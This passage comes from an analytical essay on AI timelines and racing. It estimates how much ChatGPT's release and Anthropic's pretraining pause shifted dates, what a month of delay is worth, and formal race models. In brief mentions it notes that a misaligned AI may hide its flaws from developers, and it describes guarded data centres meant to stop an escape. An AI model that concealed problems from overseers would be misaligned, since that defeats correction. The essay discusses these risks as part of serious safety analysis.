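The second link is from release dates to the date of transformative AI. The plan calls this a big leap and describes two ways it might work. In one, ChatGPT created as much excitement as the field could absorb, and from then on only time limited how fast money and talent could enter, so an earlier release would start the whole process earlier. In the other, investment depends on how impressive and profitable the best available AI is, so the timing of ChatGPT hardly matters if GPT-4 arrives on the same day either way. According to the plan, the truth probably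 lies somewhere in between. The plan also suggests that companies already in the field had a disproportionate influence on progress in those months, and that they had enough money to go at nearly full speed anyway.

Suppose ChatGPT came out three months early because of Anthropic, and a third of progress depends on new entrants and new money. If the truth is halfway between the two models, that third moves forward by a month and a half and the whole field by about two weeks. These shares are invented, but the critic's estimate of three to five months holds only if nearly all progress follows the release calendar.

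The critic replied that the months were, if anything, a lower bound, because more investment, more talent and AI's own help with research would compound. But compounding doesn't lengthen a head start, as the exponential growth example showed, and the plan's author saw no reason why moving them all forward by three months should move the final date forward by more than three. An earlier ChatGPT also gave governments an earlier warning, which could have led to rules that slow AI down.

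The critic's range is also hard to reconcile with the earlier exchange. Three to five months is 13–22 weeks, while Habryka, who was not inclined to defend AI companies, estimated the entire effect of releasing ChatGPT at 8–16 weeks. The critic also included GPT-4, but considered only the effect of releasing the models earlier, while Habryka compared releasing ChatGPT with not releasing it at all. A range that large would be more plausible if Anthropic had caused OpenAI to *develop* its models months earlier.

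The plan's author had worried more about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022 than in 2023, because one more company could do less to speed up the field once ChatGPT had drawn attention to it. Founding a company in 2021 may therefore have sped up AI by a quite different amount than keeping it going two years later.

### How a six-week delay becomes two or three days

Forecasters can now do some of this with explicit models. Their results show how little a delay to one project can affect the date.

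StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic postponed the run from November to January mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate is that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, because losing six weeks can greatly affect Anthropic's place in a close race while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

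Two or three days is only 5–7% of the six-week delay. The number is so small because, in this calculation, other research and development continues. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve their methods and give existing models further training, then use what they learn in the postponed run. They mainly lose six weeks of the new model's help with their research. If that model would make research 6% faster than the old one does, going without it for 42 days delays them by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days. (The 6% is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project's model is more detailed.) Gould and Bostock similarly attribute the modest effect of waiting periods to researchers carrying on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

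Restrictions on pretraining have a related weakness, which is that they don't cover advances made outside pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised this problem himself, and he has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that such limits would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down.

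Rules that affect every model, or research itself, have much larger effects:

- Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60–90 days before using any significantly better model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Each new model would help later, so the loss would build up.
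- The 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research that Larsen and Dean propose would cut the experiments themselves. Their example company spends 64% of its computing power on that research, so the cap would remove more than three quarters of it. That is how they get a delay of about a year.

The estimate of two or three days also holds only if Anthropic would otherwise have started the run in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. If so, the delay moved the date by less than the estimate, and perhaps not at all. Others thought a public statement would be hard to fake because someone inside the company would expose it.

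The AI Futures Project has also used a simpler conversion, which replaces dollars with AI's uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes AI research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) assumes that AI will have fully automated coding when uplift reaches about 20, and extends the current trend to find the date. In one estimate, the part of the uplift above one doubles every 3.6 months. A more cautious estimate uses five months. An act that permanently lowered that part by 10% would delay the milestone by about two and a half weeks at the faster pace and a little over three weeks at the slower one.

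### Why a doubling at Anthropic isn't a date effect

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

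The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

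METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its finding doesn't show that Anthropic has doubled the speed of AI. Estimating a date effect requires comparing the whole field as it is with the field as it would have been without Anthropic, and the first comparison can't substitute for the second for several reasons.

A company can speed up by catching up with the frontier. Suppose a developer was six months behind the frontier a year ago and is now level with it. It has made 18 months of progress in 12, which is one and a half times the normal pace, without moving the frontier. Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies, which is a reason not to apply Anthropic's own rate to the industry.

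All developers can also speed up at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a broad index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning at several companies. Anthropic's presence in the field during that acceleration doesn't show that it caused all of it. METR's starting period, March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely after that change, so the new doubling is in addition to it. Some of the new doubling may also be shared across the field, since other developers have capable AI models to help with their research too.

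The size of the lead also limits the effect. Suppose Anthropic reaches a milestone in March and its closest rival reaches it in May. If Anthropic had never existed and the rival had done everything the same, the milestone would have arrived in May, so Anthropic's own progress moved the date by two months, however fast it was. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, the direct effect of any one of them is a few months at most. A larger effect would have to come through the rivals, for example because they copied Anthropic's methods or spent more to keep up, and METR's figure doesn't measure effects of that kind.

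The finding still helps convert talent into weeks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods, so to double overall progress without extra computing power, methods must improve about two and a half to three times as fast. Given the uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers' effective labour must rise by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries are made first, and adds that the true figure could be well above or below. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about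 twelve.

By the same reasoning, hiring has a limited effect on the date. Suppose safety-minded recruits give a developer 10% more research labour for a year. By the square-root rule, its methods improve about 5% faster. If better methods account for between half and two thirds of overall progress, as Cotra's two and a half to three implies, the developer's overall progress is about 2.5–3% faster, and it gains roughly a week and a half. The field gains that week and a half only if this developer gets there first and its recruits would not have done similar work for a rival.

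## What an earlier date costs

Estimates such as Christiano's one to four weeks for ChatGPT, or Habryka's 8–16, measure lost time, not harm. Losing a week does no harm if nobody would have learned anything in it, but could do a great deal if someone would have found out how to stop a dangerous system from deceiving its makers. To convert weeks into harm, we need to know the value of a month, meaning how much one more month before the milestone would reduce catastrophic risk.

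The harm from an earlier launch depends mainly on how fast safety research lowers the risk from AI and how often other dangers, such as wars and pandemics, cause catastrophes in the meantime. Suppose that launching transformative AI today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, that each month of research removes 1% of the remaining risk, and that other dangers have a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. Waiting a month lowers the risk from AI by 1% of 20%, or 0.2 percentage points. But other dangers cause a catastrophe in 0.05% of the 80% of cases in which AI would have gone well, which adds 0.04 points. Waiting a month therefore lowers the total risk by 0.16 points, and an act that brings the launch forward by three months raises it by about half a point.

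In general, a month is worth rp − m(1 − p), where p is the risk from launching now, r is the share of that risk that a month of research removes, and m is the monthly risk from everything else. With p at 20%, the value varies a lot and can be negative:

| Share of AI risk that research removes each month | Other dangers each month | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | +0.96 points |
| 1% | 0.05% | +0.16 points |
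| 0.1% | 0.05% | −0.02 points |
| 1% | 0.5% | −0.2 points |

The value of waiting also falls over time, because 1% of a small risk is less than 1% of a large one. In the second row, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 12 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to just under 5%. In the first row, it stops after about five years. Faster safety research makes the next month more valuable but weakens the case for a long wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two dangers, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

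Because knowledge is what lowers the risk, losing one month to gain two months' worth of safety knowledge seems worthwhile. Researchers whose work advances both safety and capabilities often defend it with this argument.

### Research that has to happen in order

The forum post *A note about differential technological development* argues against this bargain with a toy model. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four 25-year pieces, which people can also work on in parallel, but adding people to a piece doesn't shorten it.

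Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, and that some project would complete all 900 of the divisible person-years but bring AGI two years closer. That is 90% of the work, measured in person-years, but AGI now arrives in 24 years, a year before anyone can finish the long pieces, so people build it without knowing how to align it. Work that does far more for safety than for capabilities can therefore still be a disaster.

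The post uses numbers that make those two years decisive. In its model, losing two years would make no difference if AGI were 40 years away, because the long pieces would still finish in time, or if it were 20 years away, because they would be too late anyway. Nobody knows how much time there is to spare. If every amount from ten years too little to ten years too much is equally likely, losing two years turns success into failure in one case out of ten. Each month lost then lowers the chance of success by 10/24 of a percentage point, or about 0.4 points.

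The model assumes that some essential part of the research must happen in sequence and that extra people can't speed it up. The author's evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics. Fields often build up around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation replaces those concepts, and a theory like general relativity seems to need someone to think for years. If alignment needs three such rounds, no number of researchers can finish it in five years. Observing how existing AI models behave is much easier to divide up, and the author thinks that people who defend capabilities work are mostly gaining that kind of progress.

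A commenter objected that these examples all come from theoretical work, which is unusually sequential, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The answer was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Another commenter asked whether building AGI also has a sequential part. If it does, research that advances only the divisible parts of both problems doesn't bring AGI much closer, and the bargain may be fine. The commenter suspected that the author thinks AGI needs few if any new insights. The success of making language models larger supports that view.

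Someone else in the thread suggested that people might not need a complete theory if they could learn to align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next. This idea matters more now than when the post appeared, because an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in three months. That would remove most of the problem, but only if people can trust the AI's work and if the work is slowed mainly by thinking rather than experiments.

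### Months near the end

This section has so far assumed that a month of research removes the same share of the risk whenever it happens. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until AGI exists, but then they can test the real system, look for the ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI becomes available, followed by diminishing returns.

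In Bostrom's scenarios, safety research removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk per year before AGI. The rate is 70% per year for the first 3.6 months after AGI and 25% for the next year, and then it falls back. A month of research at 70% a year removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk, roughly 22 times the 0.43% removed in a month at 5% a year. Bostrom assumed these rates, so the exact ratio means little, but studying the actual dangerous system seems unlikely to be less useful than guessing what it will be like.

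*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also holds that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so people should trade time now for time later. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* considered the period from when people understand the basic shape of what will become AGI until strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it was worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If the period would otherwise last a year, each added month is worth 0.04–0.08 percentage points on average. If it would last ten years, each added month is worth a tenth of that. Another commenter doubted that such a period would exist, expecting people to build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of.

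An action taken between 2017 and 2023 that made every later stage of AI come a month sooner removed a month from the early period and left the late period just as long. If losing early months does little harm, then RLHF and ChatGPT did little harm by removing weeks from that period.

However, the number of safety researchers grows over time, so if AI comes sooner, fewer of them will be there for the late period. If their number grows by 25% a year, a month's speedup means about 2% fewer researchers. Over a late period lasting a year, that loses about a week of their work. At Bostrom's rates, that week is worth about two and a half times as much as the lost early month itself. The loss is smaller if AI systems do most of the late research. Losing an early month still does less harm than losing a late one, but the difference is less than a factor of 22.

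Actions in those years may also have changed the length of the late period. Defenders of early scaling say that it made progress more gradual. In a forum discussion about whether short timelines are bad, one participant replied that investment in language models had smoothed progress at an earlier stage, and that slowing progress just before the most dangerous systems is much more valuable.

Bostrom takes the argument for late time furthest, with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research removes 10% of it per year until then. The model's advice is to skip the five years entirely, build AGI at once and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it. Bostrom's rates imply these risks at launch:

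| What developers do | Risk at launch |
|---|---|
| Build AGI at once, then wait 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| Take five years to build AGI, then launch immediately | 11.8% |
| Build AGI at once and launch immediately | 20% |

Rushing helps only if developers really do stop at the end. Bostrom acknowledges that it's unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so a leader would have little time to wait alone. The toy model's creator was more pessimistic, expecting little time at the end because several groups would make the same discoveries, researchers would publish or leak the important ideas, and excited people would talk themselves into going ahead. Anyone who defends early acceleration as a way to gain time later needs to explain who will pause and why their rivals will let them.

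### Reasons to want AI sooner

In 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that slowing AI down deserved far more thought than it was getting, and she collected the reasons people gave against it. Several of those reasons imply that delaying AI by a month can do more harm than good.

One argument is that faster work now makes progress smoother later, as GPT-3's defender argued, because scarce chips hold AI back. If researchers find powerful methods only after huge numbers of chips are already available, AI might go from harmless to dangerous in weeks. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. The argument is sound if chip production grows at the same rate either way, but companies' spending since ChatGPT has supported the critic's reply that a successful AI product makes people build more chip factories. It's also possible to slow the growth of computing power along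 with the research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's latest proposal thinks that heavy limits on the supply of computing power might by themselves provide 15–30 more years in many scenarios.

People also disagree about whether a slow takeoff is safer. In the forum discussion, its supporters hoped it would produce "warning shots", small disasters that would persuade governments to act. Others replied that it would also give competitors more time to catch up, which might do more harm than the warnings would do good.

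Another reason is that an earlier date might mean fewer rivals. In the same discussion, someone argued that Chinese companies would have less chance to lead if AI came soon, so American ones would feel less pressure to rush. The participants agreed that this mattered if AI would otherwise take 30 years, but much less if it would take ten. They also thought that American companies were several years ahead of China and much closer to each other, so they worried more about the race among American companies. That lead now looks much smaller, if Henry is right that a Chinese open model nearly matches Opus 4.8. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, argued that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If so, speeding up American developers also speeds up Chinese ones, and an earlier date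 may not leave China any further behind. Any remaining benefit is a pressure or leadership effect, so adding it to the value of a month would count it twice.

Advanced AI might also prevent other catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that grow while people delay AI, until they and the shrinking risk from AI "meet in the middle". These dangers are the m in the formula. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by 1% a month, delaying AI by a month has positive value unless the other dangers exceed 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe unrelated to AI would be more likely than not within 25 years. Only dangers that AI would remove count here, and Bostrom notes that AI just short of AGI could add to them by helping people make bioweapons. The other dangers are therefore a good argument against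 waiting for a century but a weak one against waiting for a few months or years.

### Lives lost to delay

The remaining argument for speed is that people die while they wait. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Superintelligence might cure aging if it went well. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Under those assumptions, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if the chance that AI kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

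Developers can delay a launch without giving it up, so Bostrom also calculates how long they should wait. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months, but if it starts at 50%, the best delay is over nine years. When safety research is very slow, he finds that it's better to launch at once, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

The calculation treats ordinary deaths much like the other dangers in the formula, since someone who dies the year before a cure loses as many years as someone AI kills. But it assumes a constant death rate, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, so the model overstates deaths during short delays about threefold. If the rate were 1%, to allow for today's population growing older, the best wait under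 Bostrom's formula would be more than eight years instead of eight months.

The larger objection is that this analysis counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom says so openly and doesn't claim that it supports any particular policy. In 2003 he showed that when future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper should have stated such an unusual assumption up front, because the conclusion depends on it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Still, people would die during a delay, and somebody who gives future generations little weight should value a month of delay much less than somebody who thinks extinction would be far worse than eight billion separate deaths.

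Societies already accept deaths for the sake of caution, though this doesn't show that they should. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### The proposal to wait until 2040

The strongest current case for valuing time highly is *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026 that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's data centres and publish their AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without intervention, developers would have built it in 2030.

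On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo ranked the problems that the delay should ease. Loss of control over AI comes first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons. In Axios' *First look*, he said that a delay "gives society more time to prepare". If he's right, an extra month would help with much more than alignment research, because governments and voters could also use the time.

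Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez several reasons why a few months wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide the problem until it's too late, so developers can't rely on finding failures and fixing them one at a time. Methods may change several times on the way to superintelligence, and some changes may force developers to start over. Safety measures can also take time. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he says a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

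The plan is therefore designed to gain time late in AI development. In the mid-2030s, the world stops making AI more capable once it matches top human experts, and uses it for alignment research inside heavily guarded data centres, where it can't escape even if it is misaligned.

*AI 2040 Plan A* doesn't recommend waiting as long as possible to build superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons: a treaty might collapse, a country could hide about 1.5% of its AI chips and use them to build something dangerous after more than a decade, and better hardware would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI. The scenario argues that if the race to superintelligence is going to happen, it is "Better for it to happen sooner under good conditions" (quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). Its authors take a complete stop seriously but think it would plausibly collapse within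 a decade or so. Some readers want to wait at least 25 years, partly to give people time to enhance human intelligence before anyone attempts superintelligence.

The overhang is a serious problem for the plan, because data centres would still be built during the slowdown. Kokotajlo admits that if the deal broke down, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The proposed remedy would be difficult for two governments to carry out in a crisis. Each country's new data centres would be built where its rival could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that both sides would destroy their own chips if the deal failed.

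Kokotajlo's own numbers give a rough estimate of how much risk extra time removes. He thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%. If AI turning on people means catastrophe, the plan removes at least 35 percentage points of risk over ten years, or about 0.3 points a month. But part of that reduction comes from ending the race and making research public, not from the extra time. A month also reduces risk more when two governments have agreed to hold back and can inspect each other's laboratories than it does under ordinary competition. Applying 0.3 points a month to the weeks lost because of ChatGPT would therefore overstate the risk OpenAI added, because no such agreement existed in 2022.

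## Measuring competitive pressure apart from speed

Ending the race would provide part of the benefit of Kokotajlo's plan, even if the plan gained no time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of two separate harms from a race between the United States and China. The race would leave less time for alignment research, which is a date effect, and would divert resources from safety, which is a pressure effect.

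*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for a competitive advantage. How much safety a developer sacrifices depends on what it expects to gain. Suppose being first is worth $50 billion more to a developer than being second, and skipping six weeks of safety tests would cost it an average of $5 billion in accidents. If its nearest rival is six months behind, skipping the tests might raise its chance of being first by two percentage points. That is worth $1 billion, so the developer runs the tests. If the rival is one month behind, skipping them might raise the chance by 30 points, which is worth $15 billion, so the developer skips them.

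Pressure therefore rises when a rival gets closer or the prize gets bigger, and neither change has to affect when the AI arrives. The $5 billion includes only the developer's own losses. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so skipping tests can be profitable for the company even when it is terrible for everyone else.

The chip factory that opened early moved the date without adding pressure, because every rival stayed just as far behind. A general speed-up shrinks those gaps, which can add pressure unless testing speeds up too. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. That figure measures speed and doesn't show whether anyone has become less careful. Suppose such help makes every developer twice as fast. A rival that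 was four months behind is now two months behind, because it can do the same work in half the time. If six weeks of tests still take six weeks, they now use up about 70% of the lead instead of 35%.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety several teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. The model has these rules:

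1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

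The enmity between teams is e. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The importance of skill relative to risk-taking is µ. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so a weak team can often win by being reckless if µ is 0.5, but rarely if µ is 10.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose. The result depends on whether the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

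If two teams know nothing, and µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 to it because its AI works half the time, so it would gain 0.005. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and in those cases its AI would be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.005. Neither team can therefore do better by changing its safety level. With n teams, each chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

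If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. Weak teams cut safety most because a team's own low safety hurts it only when it wins, and they rarely win. Their cuts bring the teams' scores closer together, so a strong team also gains more from each cut it makes.

If everyone knows everything, the gap between the top two teams decides the outcome. Suppose their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity (e) is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would prefer a nearly 30% chance of success to letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, so that the other team would need to give up all safety to catch up. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. With enmity of 0.5, the leader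 could choose a safety level of 0.4, because the other team would have less to gain by beating it.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety if capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 | Average risk of disaster over all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 50% |
| Their own capability | 0.4 | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.2 | 67% |

In every row the more capable team wins, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, so the cuts don't change the winner. They also don't change any dates, because the model doesn't include time, so all the added risk is a pressure effect.

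Adding teams usually raises the risk. In this example, going from two teams to five raises it to 80% if the teams know nothing and to 83% in the other two cases. When capabilities are public, this happens partly because the average lead shrinks from a third of the full range of capabilities to a sixth.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

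The most surprising result is that the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it's better for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if they know only their own and 67% if they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought that total ignorance was close to the situation in AI research in 2013, when people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. That assumption is much less realistic now that companies can compare their models on public tests and forecast how much better a larger model will be.

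### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models both when AGI arrives and how risky it is. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed gives a firm a better chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making that AGI safe.

They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads the firms to put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off on average. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

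Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical number and more dangerous if it is above.

A much simpler race with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Each of n firms has R units of resources and spends a share a of them on speed. The chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe is also a. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm 1. Each unit spent on speed adds 1 to the rate at which AGI arrives, and firms discount the future at a rate of 1. No firm wants to change its share when

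1 − 4a = aR(1 − a − na) / (1 + naR).

The left side is the gain from a little more speed, after subtracting the extra danger. The right side is the value of the race as it stands, which a firm gives up if its own AGI ends the race now. Solving for a gives these results:

| Firms | Resources of each firm | Total spending on speed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.2 | 22% |
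| 2 | 10 | 4.3 | 21% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 | 29% |
| 10 | 10 | 31 | 31% |

Dividing ten units of resources among ten firms instead of two raises spending on speed from 2.2 to 2.9 and the risk from 22% to 29%. Multiplying each firm's resources by ten makes AGI arrive much sooner in both cases, but it lowers the risk when there are two firms and raises it when there are ten.

The critical number of firms here is three. With two firms, each expects to gain from the race on average. More resources bring that gain closer and make it more valuable, so a firm has less reason to gamble on a quick win. With ten firms, each expects a loss, and more resources bring that loss closer. Winning now therefore looks better by comparison, even with a less safe AGI.

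This is why the date of AGI and competitive pressure need to be measured separately. If donors or investors give AI companies more money and AGI comes sooner, we can't tell from the earlier date whether the companies became more or less careful. If there were only a few companies, limiting each one's chips could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda suggesting that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones so they can afford both safety and new capabilities.

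### When rivals can respond

In the models so far, firms can't watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, between 0 (a complete pause) and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

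A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. "Racing" means always going at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with the safety threshold. What the firms do depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes once they are above the threshold:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race. Both firms' profits grow so much faster when they race that even an enforceable agreement to slow down wouldn't appeal to them.
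- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would rather pace, but neither will slow down if the other is certain to race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 would therefore lead to racing in the first case and allow lasting restraint in the second. A firm gives up less by keeping to the threshold when the threshold rises quickly. Safety research could therefore reduce competitive pressure as well as solve technical problems, a possible benefit that people rarely mention.

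In the middle range, both firms race even though both would be better off if both slowed down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced, but that loss is enough to keep it racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder still. A company that uses a model internally for six months before outsiders learn about it can break an agreement and race for that long before its rival notices. With g = 0.5, that gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress.

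### Where the models disagree

The two papers disagree about information partly because the competitors in them learn different things. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how much safety they cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival slow down and then do the same. Both results could be true of the same industry. Publishing a model's test scores could intensify a close race, while letting inspectors confirm that a training run has stopped could ease it.

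Even that kind of openness can backfire. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a firm can't restart once it stops, and that its rival learns of the stop after a delay. Each firm would then prefer to keep going until it is sure the other has stopped. If they trust each other moderately, slightly faster detection can eliminate an outcome where both stop at once, because each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Much faster detection restores that outcome. If detection is very slow, both might keep going until disaster strikes.

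Researchers disagree more sharply about whether greater danger makes developers more careful. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it makes no difference, because everyone suffers the same catastrophe whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% whatever one developer does, that developer faces the same expected loss whether it races or waits, so only the prize affects its choice. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe makes more launches irrational for the world without preventing any of them, and that small disasters wouldn't stop the race either.

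The argument fails if a developer can affect the risk. Suppose that racing gives it a 50% chance of a prize worth 1 but raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. If the prize has value only when catastrophe is avoided, the expected gain from racing is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. Since racing adds 5 percentage points of risk, the developer should wait if a catastrophe is more than 0.425 / 0.05 = 8.5 times as bad as winning is good. Tan's conclusion is most plausible for a developer that is sure its rivals will go ahead and will be no safer. Anthropic's six-week delay may provide some evidence. If OpenAI and Google also hold back, that would support the models in which restraint spreads, but if they use the time to catch up, that would support Tan's conclusion.

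Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors have a more hopeful model, in which a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Making that commitment convincing is difficult, since a company can usually change its own rules.

### What outsiders can observe

We can't use any of these models to measure how strong competitive pressure is today, but we can use them to identify signs of it. Each sign can also change for other reasons.

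| Sign | Why it might show pressure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More developers near the frontier | More rivals usually means less safety | Copying a leader has become easier |
| Smaller gaps between them | Skipping tests is more likely to decide who wins | All developers have sped up, so the same gap takes less time to close |
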